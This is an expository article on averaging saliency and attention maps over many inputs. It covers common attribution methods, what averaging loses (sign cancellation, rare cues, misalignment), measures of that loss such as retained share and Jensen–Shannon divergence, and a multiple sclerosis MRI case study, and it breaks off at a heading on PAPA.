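# Saliency and attention maps averaged over many inputs: what is lost, how stable they are, and how they compare with single-input maps

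## What is an averaged saliency map and how is it made?

A saliency map is an array that scores each part of one input for its influence on a model's output. There is a score for each pixel or patch of a photograph, each word of a sentence, or each electrode and moment of a brain-wave recording. Researchers usually draw the array as a heatmap over the input. Each score is called an attribution, and with many methods it is positive if that part of the input raised the output and negative if it lowered it. An attention map is a related array found inside transformers, the network design behind today's large language models. It contains the weights the network uses to combine information from different positions in its input.

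A saliency or attention map describes a single input. An averaged map takes the mean of these maps at each location over a set of images, patients, sentences or game frames, to describe what a model does in general. The meaning of the result depends mostly on decisions made before averaging: which scoring method and inputs to use, and how to make each location mean the same thing in every input.

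### Where the scores come from

In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel affects the class score. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) built saliency maps from these derivatives in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the colour channels, which leaves one non-negative number per pixel.

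A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and it can be zero for a feature that counts for a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

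$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up exactly to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output score. In its basic form, each neuron passes its share of the score to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance at a pixel counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance as evidence against it. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, distributes the difference between the outputs for the actual input and for a reference input that the user picks.

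Class activation maps use the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each unit produces a small grid of activations. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, weighted each grid by its importance for the class, summed the grids and enlarged the sum to the size of the image. The resulting map is coarse; two of their networks used 14 by 14 grids. The original method needs a particular final layer, but Grad-CAM does not. Grad-CAM gets the weights by averaging the gradients over each grid, and it keeps only positive contributions (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

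Occlusion needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball".

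Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed Shapley-value scores under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. These scores use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To score a feature, the rule adds it to every possible subset of the other features, measures how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average of the changes. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical versions approximate this average. LIME, an older method that Lundberg and Lee bring under the same framework, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

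These methods can disagree even on a function simple enough to check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues take the minimum of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, which limits the result, while the Shapley rule splits the credit equally. Each answer is correct under its method's rule for dividing credit, so averaging over inputs will not reconcile the two methods.

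### Attention maps

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Every position in the input has a query vector and a key vector. For each position, the network takes the dot product of its query with every key, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions in each vector, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into non-negative weights that sum to one. These weights form that position's row of the attention map. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned projections. The original model had eight heads in each of six encoder layers, so the encoder alone produces 48 maps for a single sentence.

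An attention weight has no sign and does not refer to a particular output. It records one step of the computation, so a large weight does not by itself show a large effect on the answer. A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually affects the model's output. Saliency maps may also be unfaithful, though they are at least designed to measure effects on the output directly.

### Why people average

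A single map doesn't show whether the next input would give a similar one. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies, distinguishes local explanations, which concern individual samples, from global ones, which concern how the model works. Averaging local maps is an easy way to get something like a global explanation.

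Researchers often average saliency maps to find a pattern shared by many inputs. *Anticipation Before Action* (2026) studies networks that use brain waves to tell whether a person wearing a mixed-reality headset means to select an object or is only looking at it. It averages LIME maps over correctly classified samples and 28 participants to obtain "a stable picture" of the features each network relies on. *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier cancer research that summarised each group of tumours by the mean saliency of every gene over all the samples in the group. In engineering, *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) averages scores over many predictions to find features that "consistently influence" a model of equipment failures, although a mean alone cannot distinguish a steady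 influence from an occasional large one.

Averaged maps are also used to audit models. Munroe and colleagues mention cases in which a model makes the right decision for the wrong reason. The reason may be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is unrelated to the intended task. A highlight at the edge of the scan is harder to dismiss as an accident when it appears in the mean of several hundred maps than when it appears in only one. Some researchers also need a group result to compare with other group results. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) averages a brain-age network's saliency maps and the subjects' connectivity maps over all subjects, then compares the top 20% of locations in each average.

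### The formula and its target

Write $A(f, x)$ for the map that a chosen method produces for model $f$ and input $x$. The averaged map over $n$ inputs is

$$\bar{A}_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(f, x_i)$$

and if the inputs are random draws from a population $P$, it estimates the expected map

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[A(f, x)\right].$$

The expected map is defined for a fixed model, population and method. The model $f$ is one trained network with one set of weights. The population is whatever the inputs were actually drawn from, so scans from a single hospital estimate the expected map for that hospital's patients, and a claim about patients elsewhere needs further argument. The method $A$ covers every setting, including the baseline and the output being explained. The gap between $\bar{A}_n$ and the expected map is sampling error, which shrinks as $n$ grows, at a rate that depends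 on how much the maps vary.

For a linear model, the gradient is the same at every input, so the averaged gradient map equals each single-input map and averaging loses no information. A deep network's gradient differs between inputs, so the averaged map may not resemble any of the single-input maps.

### Other averages with the same formula

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study the expression above, but their $x_i$ are copies of a single image with changed colours or added noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known average of this kind in *SmoothGrad*. They noticed that gradients can fluctuate sharply between two images that look the same to a person, so they added random noise to one image many times, computed a gradient map for each noisy copy and took the mean. Noise of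 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well on their image network, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed the result. The mean is a smoother map for that one image and carries no information about other images. It can serve as the $A(f, x_i)$ in a population average, and the final figure is then an average of averages.

Averages over attention heads also stay within one input. For images, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds the vectors of patch weights from the $K$ heads in a layer and divides by $K$. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), which introduced attention rollout, a way of tracing attention through successive layers, averages over all heads at each layer "for simplicity", and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still builds on a head-averaged matrix. This averaging is in some tension with the reason for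 having several heads. Vaswani and colleagues used them so that the model could draw on different kinds of information at different positions at once, and a mean merges the heads' separate weights.

Researchers can also average maps over models while holding the input fixed. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) finds that, when networks differ only in the randomness of their training, the gradient maps of ensembles agree with one another more than those of individual networks do. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) reports that an ensemble largely evens out explanation errors specific to one model. An average over models describes what a training procedure tends to produce for a given input, whereas the averaged map defined by the formula describes one trained model across many inputs.

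### The procedure in a study of multiple sclerosis

In *Investigation of Deep-Learning-Driven Identification of Multiple Sclerosis Patients* (2020), Lopatina, Ropele and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish people with multiple sclerosis, an immune disease that damages the brain and spinal cord, from healthy people. They used a type of MRI scan that is sensitive to iron and shows veins clearly. Their study followed the usual steps, and a choice at each step shaped the final map.

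The first choice is the population and the output. The team had scans from 184 patients and 66 healthy people, drew 66 of the patients at random to balance the groups, and put half of each group into the test set. Each person contributed one two-dimensional image. The team averaged maps only for test subjects whom the network classified correctly, and kept patients and healthy people separate, so each average includes at most 33 maps. Restricting the set to correct cases is common (the headset study did it too), but it makes the population depend on the model. The expected map is then the one for people this network classifies correctly, and it excludes the misclassified cases, which an auditor might most want to see.

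Most methods require a choice of which class score to explain. Unlike its raw score, a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

Lopatina and colleagues tried gradient maps, LRP and DeepLIFT, and chose among them with a perturbation test. They replaced square regions of each test image with random values, starting with the regions with the highest scores in the map, until they had altered about a third of the image, and tracked how fast the network's score for the class fell. A faster fall indicates a more faithful map. DeepLIFT did slightly better than LRP. Gradient maps did much worse than either, though still better than a random order. The team had weaker grounds for two other choices. It picked the propagation rules that gave less noisy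 heatmaps, and it used a blurred copy of the scan as DeepLIFT's reference input because this gave "the most promising results". The team ran the perturbation test only on single-input maps, so the results support the maps that go into the average but don't show whether the average itself is faithful.

The third step is alignment, which brings the maps into common coordinates. Heads differ in size and shape, so pixel (80, 100) may lie in a vein in one person and beside it in another. Lopatina and colleagues computed the transformation that fits each person's scan to that of one reference subject and applied it to the person's heatmap. They then blurred each heatmap with a 5 by 5 Gaussian kernel, which reduces the effect of small remaining mismatches but loses fine detail. Some data need no alignment, because a gene is the same gene in every tumour sample and electrodes have standard places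 on the scalp. In ordinary photographs, however, a given pixel doesn't correspond to any particular part of an object.

Fourth, the average can be signed or absolute. A signed average lets positive and negative attributions cancel, while an absolute average drops the signs first. The radio-network framework sets this with a parameter that is 0 for ordinary sums and 1 for sums of absolute values. The right setting depends on what the sign means in the data. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, although the ball is equally important in both. SHAP scores can cancel completely. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the population mean, so the signed average over that population is zero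 whatever the weight.

The order of operations also matters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores within each segment of an image before taking the absolute value, so opposite signals can cancel within a segment but not between images.

The choice of scale depends on whether an input with large scores should count for more than one with small scores. Dividing each map by its own largest value makes the inputs count more equally. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a fixed scale, with normalised LRP maps running from −1 (against the class) to 1 (for it). Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping extreme values at the 99th percentile, because a few outlying pixels can turn the rest of a picture black. Lopatina and colleagues kept the signs of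 the scores and mention no rescaling before averaging.

The last step is to take the mean. When people contribute several inputs each, pooling all the inputs gives more weight to people with more of them, which averaging within each person first prevents. The multiple sclerosis study avoided this problem by using one image per person. For display, the team kept only the highest 5% of positive values and the strongest 5% of negative values in each average.

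### What the averages showed, and the checks on them

In the individual heatmaps, the relevant points were mostly on or right beside veins. The averages showed broader areas: a band along the outer edge of the brain, a frontal region around the tips of the fluid-filled ventricles, and a region at the back of the head. Most areas that counted towards "patient" in one group's average counted against "healthy" in the other group's.

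Lopatina and colleagues then repeated the analysis on neighbouring slices of the brain and on scans with other echo times, the delay between the scanner's pulse and its reading of the signal. They had five echo times, from about 8 to 29 milliseconds. In the abstract they call the pattern stable across echo times, but their detailed results are more mixed. The frontal and rear regions recurred, but relevance peaked at the back of the head for the third echo and at the front for the fifth. The band along the edge and the healthy group's pattern also changed from echo to echo. When the team trained one network on all five echoes together, the frontal region lost much of its relevance. They compared the maps using descriptions and pictures, with no similarity score, so it is fair to call the rough location of the main regions stable, but not their relative importance.

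The team also trained a new network for each slice and for each single echo time, so both $f$ and the inputs changed from one average to the next. Agreement between the averages is reassuring because it held despite both changes, but a difference could come from either the scans or the retraining. The cause can't be identified from accuracy, which stayed between 91 and 95% throughout.

The team also used the averages to guide further analysis. It compared image brightness between patients and healthy people in the two recurring regions and across the whole slice, and found patients' values higher in all three. The whole-slice comparison is the most telling because it used every point in the brain and so did not depend on the heatmaps, yet the difference was still large (1.5 standard deviations of one group). The classifier may therefore have used a shortcut. Lopatina and colleagues ask whether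 uneven brightness that differs between the groups, which they had not corrected for, might be driving the classification. In a brief test with corrected images, the relevant points still lay close to veins, but accuracy fell to about 80%, and they left the reason for the drop to future work.

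## What does averaging remove, and how can the loss be measured?

An averaged map keeps only the mean score at each location, so very different sets of maps can have the same average. Averaging mostly loses five kinds of information: where each map's high scores were, which locations were important together, the signs of individual scores, what happened on rare inputs, and fine differences blurred by poor alignment.

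### Where each map fell, and what went together

Suppose ten maps cover the same ten locations, and each map has a score of 1 at a different location and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.1 everywhere. It looks like the map of a model that relies a little on every location, although this model relied on only one location for each input.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) uses artificial data of this kind. Each series has 20,000 time points, with two bursts of faster waves at random places in the first 10,000. The label depends on whether the frequencies of the two bursts add up to more than a threshold. A faithful map of one series would highlight the two bursts. An average over many series would show a low plateau across the first half, which nobody could use to find the bursts in a particular series. The plateau was still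 enough for the researchers, who wanted to know which data they could discard before training a slower classifier. Their best configuration kept the whole first half and nothing from the second.

Averaging also loses information about which locations score high together. Suppose each map has four locations, A to D. In one set of maps, half score 1 at A and B and 0 elsewhere, and the other half score 1 at C and D and 0 elsewhere. In a second set, the pairs are A with C and B with D. Both sets average to 0.5 at every location, so a reader can't tell from the average which locations the model used together.

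The multichannel version of the same artificial data has 40 channels, 20 of them informative, and each sample has its two bursts in two informative channels picked at random. If an ideal map gave those two channels a score of 1 and the rest 0, every informative channel would average about 0.1. The average would separate informative channels from uninformative ones, but it would not show that the label depends on two channels at once, or which of the 190 possible pairs mattered in a given sample.

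### Opposite signs

If a location scores +0.8 on half the inputs and −0.8 on the rest, its signed average is 0 and its absolute average is 0.8. A signed average of 0 can therefore mean that the location never matters or that it matters a lot, but in opposite directions on different inputs.

Serramazza and colleagues compute two scores for each feature, where $A_i$ is the feature's attribution on input $i$:

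$$s_{\text{avg}} = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\right| \qquad\qquad s_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i|$$

The size of the signed average is lower for features whose attributions have mixed signs, because positive and negative values cancel. The absolute average, which is the mean of the attributions' sizes, is high for features with strong attributions in either direction. The size of the signed average can never exceed the absolute average, and the two are equal only if no attributions cancel. They can also rank features in opposite orders. A feature with an attribution of +0.8 on half the inputs and -0.8 on the other half scores 0 on the first measure and 0.8 on the second, while a feature with a steady +0.3 scores 0.3 on both.

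Serramazza and colleagues rank the features by each score, cut each ranking at its "elbow" (roughly, where the scores stop falling steeply) and keep only the features that pass both cuts. This would remove the ±0.8 feature, although it has the larger effect on every input. Removing it is reasonable if mixed signs mean that the feature's role is uncertain, but a mistake if its effect depends on its value. In the artificial task, a high frequency favours one class and a low frequency the other, so an informative channel would have mixed signs if the scores always explained the same class. If they explained whichever class the model predicted, supporting evidence would be positive in both cases and less would cancel in the average.

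On the multichannel data, the best configuration kept 19 of the 20 informative channels and no others, so cancellation evidently did little harm there. Three other configurations kept between 2 and 9. The main experiments vary the scoring method and the reference input but always combine both sign rules, so they don't show how well either rule works alone.

Both rules also miss some cancellation, because the researchers first average the signed attributions over time to get one score per channel. A channel at +0.8 in the first half of every series and −0.8 in the second half gets 0 from both rules. In *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, the choice between ordinary and absolute sums comes at this earlier step. With ordinary sums, scores can cancel first over time and then over inputs. The framework prunes any feature whose final score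 is close to zero, but cancellation can produce such a score, so pruning needs other evidence. In that study, removing the weather data gave a model with half the parameters and a higher F1 score. This shows that a model can do without the weather data, though the original model may still have used it.

### Rare inputs

A cue that scores 1.0 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest averages 0.02, so it ranks below a cue that scores 0.05 on every input. Averaging absolute values gives the same ranking, because none of the scores are negative. The average is the product of how often a cue matters and how much it matters when it does, and neither can be recovered from the average alone.

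For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work. Some already knew that such rankings can miss rare features with a large influence. The researchers then examined a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP score but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme losses.

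Averaging also produces the opposite error in the same model. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, ahead of hours worked per week at 0.43. Yet capital gain was among the three strongest features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. A rare cue can disappear from an average or look like one the model relies on generally, depending on how large its scores are on the few inputs where it matters. Other summaries, such as the range, can recover some of what the mean leaves out.

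This may be the most serious loss for an audit, since a shortcut matters even if it affects only 2% of patients. Okeson and colleagues make a similar point about fairness: an average can hide harmful behaviour towards one group, such as older patients.

### Differences hidden by misalignment

Averaging relies on each location meaning the same thing in every input. Suppose each map in one group has a single nonzero score, 1, at pixel 5, and each map in another group has it at pixel 6. If imperfect alignment shifts a third of each group's maps one pixel to the left and another third one pixel to the right, the first group's average is 1/3 at pixels 4, 5 and 6, and the second's is 1/3 at pixels 5, 6 and 7. The absolute differences between the two averages then add up to 2/3, compared with 2 under perfect alignment.

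More inputs don't help. If $m$ is the correctly aligned map and $p(\delta)$ is the proportion of maps shifted by $\delta$, the average settles on

$$\bar{A}(u) = \sum_{\delta} p(\delta)\, m(u - \delta),$$

which is a blurred copy of $m$.

Averaging signed maps can cancel scores entirely, which is worse than blurring them. Gradient maps often have positive and negative scores side by side. Suppose the true map is (+1, −1, 0) and half the maps are shifted one pixel to the right, giving (0, +1, −1). The signed average is (+0.5, 0, −0.5), so the middle pixel averages zero even though its score has a magnitude of 1 in every map.

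A reader can't tell from an averaged map whether a broad region comes from misalignment or from real differences between inputs. The broad regions in the multiple sclerosis averages could come from the imperfect alignment, from differences in where people's veins lie, or from the team's deliberate blurring.

### The retained share

A simple way to measure the loss is to compare the size of the averaged map with the size of the maps that went into it. The squared norm of a map, $\lVert A \rVert^2$, is the sum of its squared scores. The retained share is

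$$R = \frac{\lVert \bar{A} \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert A_i \rVert^2}.$$

To see what it measures, write each map as the average plus a deviation, $A_i = \bar{A} + D_i$. Then

$$\lVert A_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{A} \rVert^2 + 2\langle \bar{A}, D_i \rangle + \lVert D_i \rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two maps location by location and adding up. The deviations sum to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over inputs:

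$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \lVert A_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{A} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \lVert A_i - \bar{A} \rVert^2.$$

The mean squared norm of the single maps therefore splits exactly into the part that the average keeps and the variation around the average. $R$ is the first part as a fraction of the total. It is 1 when all the maps are identical and 0 when they cancel completely. $R$ also depends on whether the average keeps the signs of the values. For the location at ±0.8, $R$ is 0 with signs and 1 without them.

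*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a similar ratio to measure the "coherence" of gradients from different training examples. The ratio is the average dot product between pairs of gradients, divided by the value this average would have if all the gradients were identical. The same calculation on maps gives $R$, because the squared norm of an average equals the average dot product over all pairs, including each map paired with itself.

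Those self-pairs inflate the retained share in small samples. If $n$ maps have equal norm and every dot product between different maps is zero, the retained share is still $1/n$. A retained share of 10% is therefore no evidence of agreement among ten maps, but it is among a thousand, where the share without agreement would be only 0.1%.

### The loss in bits

Attention maps, and saliency maps scaled to sum to one, allow a second measure. Each of them is a probability distribution over locations, and its entropy

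$$H(A) = -\sum_{u} A(u)\log_2 A(u)$$

measures in bits how spread out it is. A map with all its weight on one location has an entropy of 0. A map spread evenly over four locations has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of four equally likely places.

The average of several maps is at least as spread out as the maps typically are. The loss is the difference:

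$$L = H(\bar{A}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(A_i).$$

We can rewrite $L$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution $q$ stands in for another distribution $p$. It is the sum of $p(u)\log_2[p(u)/q(u)]$ over all locations, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The average divergence of the single maps from their mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{KL}(A_i \,\|\, \bar{A}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{u} A_i(u)\log_2 A_i(u) - \sum_{u}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} A_i(u)\right]\log_2 \bar{A}(u).$$

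The first term on the right is minus the average entropy. The expression in square brackets is $\bar{A}(u)$, so the second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the average, and the two terms sum to $L$.

This quantity is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ordinary version compares two distributions with their midpoint, and *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) gives a version for any number of equally weighted distributions. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo, 2008) gives the same equalities for any weights and connects them to mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another.

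Suppose we pick one of the $n$ inputs at random, then pick a location at random with the probabilities in that input's map. If we don't know which input was picked, the location follows the averaged map, and our uncertainty about it is $H(\bar{A})$. If we do know, our uncertainty is on average the mean entropy of the single maps. The difference, $L$, is how much knowing the input reduces our uncertainty about the location. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) explains the same idea through overlap: if the distributions don't overlap, a location reveals which one it came from, and the more they overlap, the less it reveals.

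$L$ can't be larger than $\log_2 n$ or than the logarithm of the number of locations, so a small sample limits how large it can be. In expectation, a small sample also understates the loss in the whole population, whether the loss is measured by $L$ or by the retained share.

Both $1 - R$ and $L$ describe what even the best single map leaves out. In *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005) study a family of error measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. They prove that for every measure in the family, the mean is the single representative with the smallest expected error. This minimum error is the variance for squared distance and the mutual information for KL divergence. So no other single map could do better than the average on either criterion.

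That result depends on measuring the KL divergence from each single map to the summary. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) shows that reversing the direction gives a different summary, which for attention is the softmax of the averaged raw scores. For example, the ordinary mean of the two-location maps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.7, 0.3), while averaging their raw scores first gives (0.75, 0.25). Anyone who reports an "average attention map" should state which average they used.

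### Three sets of maps with the same average

If four maps each have all their weight in a different quadrant of an image, their average has 0.25 in every quadrant. The average has an entropy of 2 bits and each single map has an entropy of 0, so the loss by this measure is 2 bits. The squared norm of the average is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and that of each single map is 1, so the average retains 25% of the squared norm.

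Four uniform maps, with 0.25 in every quadrant, have the same average as before, but that average equals each map, so averaging loses nothing. An intermediate case has two maps spread evenly over the top half of the image and two over the bottom half.

| Four single-input maps | Average in each quadrant | Loss | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on a different quadrant | 0.25 | 2 bits | 25% |
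| Two on the top half, two on the bottom half | 0.25 | 1 bit | 50% |
| All uniform | 0.25 | 0 bits | 100% |

Since all three sets have the same average, nobody can work out the loss from the averaged map alone. The loss has to be calculated while the single maps are still available. This takes little extra computation, because a program only needs to keep running totals of the squared norms and the entropies alongside the running total of the maps.

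Neither number shows which kind of information was lost. If two maps in the second set instead covered the left half and two covered the right half, the loss would still be 1 bit and the retained share 50%, although different quadrants would be grouped together.

The two measures can also disagree, and the retained share is better at revealing rare inputs with large scores. In the earlier example of a rare and a common cue, the retained share is about 13%, because squaring gives the few large scores a lot of weight. If we scale each map to sum to one, the loss is only about 0.13 bits out of a possible 1, because each input then counts equally and 98% of them have the same map.

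The order reverses when all the maps share one high peak. Suppose every map puts half its weight on the same location and spreads the other half evenly over one of four separate blocks of 250 locations. The average retains 99.7%, because the shared peak dominates the sum of squares, but it loses 1 bit. If the peak is removed and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, the average retains 25% and loses 2 bits.

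Language models often have such a peak. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, put an average of 57% of its attention on the first token (a word or part of a word) of a sentence. Some heads put more than 97% there. The first token seemed to serve as a default target when nothing elsewhere was relevant, and the researchers left that token out of their analysis.

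The researchers then measured how far each head's attention departs from its average over sentences. They added up the absolute differences and divided by twice the total attention, which gives a number between 0 and 1. This number is 0.75 for the quadrant maps and 0 for the uniform maps. One GPT-2 head, which attends to the previous token, scored 0.004, so its averaged map is almost identical to each single map. Heads that respond to content have higher values. The researchers used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, to have enough data at each position.

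Vig and Belinkov decided against using the variance because, once they had removed the first token, many heads had weights close to zero almost everywhere. This made the variance tiny even for heads that responded strongly to content. Li and colleagues use the variance per entry to decide which heads to replace with a fixed pattern, but they warn that it depends on how concentrated the attention is. In one test of 118 heads, variance was lower when attention was more evenly spread (a rank correlation of −0.80). Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since spreading attention over more entries makes each weight smaller. If the four quadrant maps cover 400 pixels instead of 4, the variance per pixel is 10,000 times smaller, but the retained share is still 25% and the loss is still 2 bits.

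Li and colleagues also tried a score equal to $L$, calculated for each row of the attention map and averaged over rows. Both scores measure how well a fixed pattern reproduces the attention weights, but testing whether the model needs the variation that the pattern leaves out requires an experiment on the model.

### Scaling changes which inputs count

Scaling each map before averaging changes both the average and the measured loss. Suppose one input has the map (10, 0) and nine others have (0, 1). The plain average is (1.0, 0.9), so a single input determines which location ranks first. If we divide each map by its sum, the average becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the order reverses. Both averages are legitimate. The first describes the total influence of each location, and the second describes the typical input.

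Scaling can also give too much weight to inputs whose maps are close to zero. A map of (0.001, 0) becomes (1, 0) and then counts as much as any other. Vig and Belinkov had this problem when they calculated entropy. If a token gives 99% of its attention to the first token, removing that part and rescaling the rest multiplies the remaining weights by 100. They left out tokens that gave more than 90% of their attention to the first token, to keep these small remainders from having too much influence.

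The choice of divisor matters too. Take a sharp map, (1, 0, 0, 0), and a flat one with equal scores at all four locations:

- Dividing each map by its largest score gives an average in which the first location is 2 times as high as the others.
- Dividing by the norm makes it 3 times as high.
- Dividing by the sum makes it 5 times as high.

Dividing by the largest score gives more weight to flat maps, because all of their scores become 1. Dividing by the sum gives every map the same total, but sharp maps still have higher peaks. Dividing by the norm suits the retained share best, because each map then contributes equally to the denominator and $R$ becomes the average cosine similarity between pairs of maps.

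Dividing a signed map by the sum of its scores inflates them when the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For example, the scores (+5, −4.9) sum to 0.1, so they become (50, −49). Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this. With integrated gradients, either method discards information, because the scores sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline.

### Not all variation comes from the model

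A low retained share shows that the single-input maps differ, but the difference may come from noise in the scoring method rather than from how the model treats the inputs.

Let each map be $s + \xi_i$, where $s$ is the same for every input and $\xi_i$ is independent noise with a mean of zero. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), which studies averages of training gradients, gives the standard result for this set-up: averaging $m$ vectors divides the expected squared norm of the noise by $m$. Suppose $s$ has a squared norm of 1 and the noise in each map has an expected squared norm of 3. In an average of 100 maps, the noise has an expected squared norm of only 0.03, so the average is close to $s$. The retained share is still only about 26%, nearly the same as for the four quadrant maps, where averaging removed everything that distinguished one input from another. Because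 averaging has removed only noise in this case, the average is a better guide to each input than that input's own map.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes fine-grained artefacts in the raw gradient maps of image classifiers. It also describes VarGrad, a method that marks where the gradient is unstable under small changes to the input. These fluctuations may be noise from the attribution method or something the network learned, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats the question as unsettled.

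When a method uses random sampling, repeated runs on the same input show how much of the variation between maps is sampling noise. The radio-network study, for example, estimates SHAP scores from random samples of feature subsets, so two runs on the same input give slightly different maps. If the variance over all maps is 3 and the variance between repeated runs on one input is 2, differences between inputs account for only the remaining 1. A plain gradient map is the same on every run, so this check doesn't work. Researchers can compare maps of slightly altered copies of the input instead, but they must then decide again whether the fluctuations belong to the model. The network computes attention weights exactly, so variation in them is a real difference in that step of the computation, though it need not affect the output.

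### Reading individuals from averages

Even a precise average describes a group, and drawing conclusions about individuals from group figures is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William S. Robinson published the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 United States census. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy (a correlation of about −0.53), but immigrants themselves were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (a correlation of about +0.12 across individuals). The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants tended to live in states where the native-born population was more literate.

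Okeson and colleagues mention the ecological fallacy as a risk of relying on a single summary of attributions. In its simplest form, the fallacy is to treat the mean as the typical case. Suppose a location scores +9 on one input in ten and −0.5 on the other nine. The signed average is +0.45, which suggests that the location supports the prediction, but it counts against the prediction for nine inputs out of ten. A doctor who explains one patient's result with the averaged map for all patients risks making the same mistake.

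Robinson's version, in which a correlation changes sign, can also occur with maps. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients. At the first, the model relies on region A for 10% of patients and on region B for a different 10%. At the second, each figure is 40%, again with no overlap. If a region scores 1 when the model relies on it and 0 otherwise, the correlation between the two scores across all patients is −0.33. But the averaged maps are (0.1, 0.1) for the first hospital and (0.4, 0.4) for the second. Because both averages rise together, a reader could easily conclude that the model uses the regions in combination, although it never uses both for the same patient.

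## Does a transformer still work when its attention is replaced by the average?

Averaging attention maps can remove most of what distinguishes one text from another, but the model may not need what was removed. A direct test is to replace the model's real maps with the average and measure how well it still performs. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, ran this test on six language models with a method called PAPA. When each attention head used one fixed map for every input, performance fell by only 8% on average. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on generative models, which write text one token at a time, partly support this result. Many heads can work with a constant map, especially after further training, but predicting words and looking things up in a text depend on heads whose attention varies with the content.

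### How PAPA works

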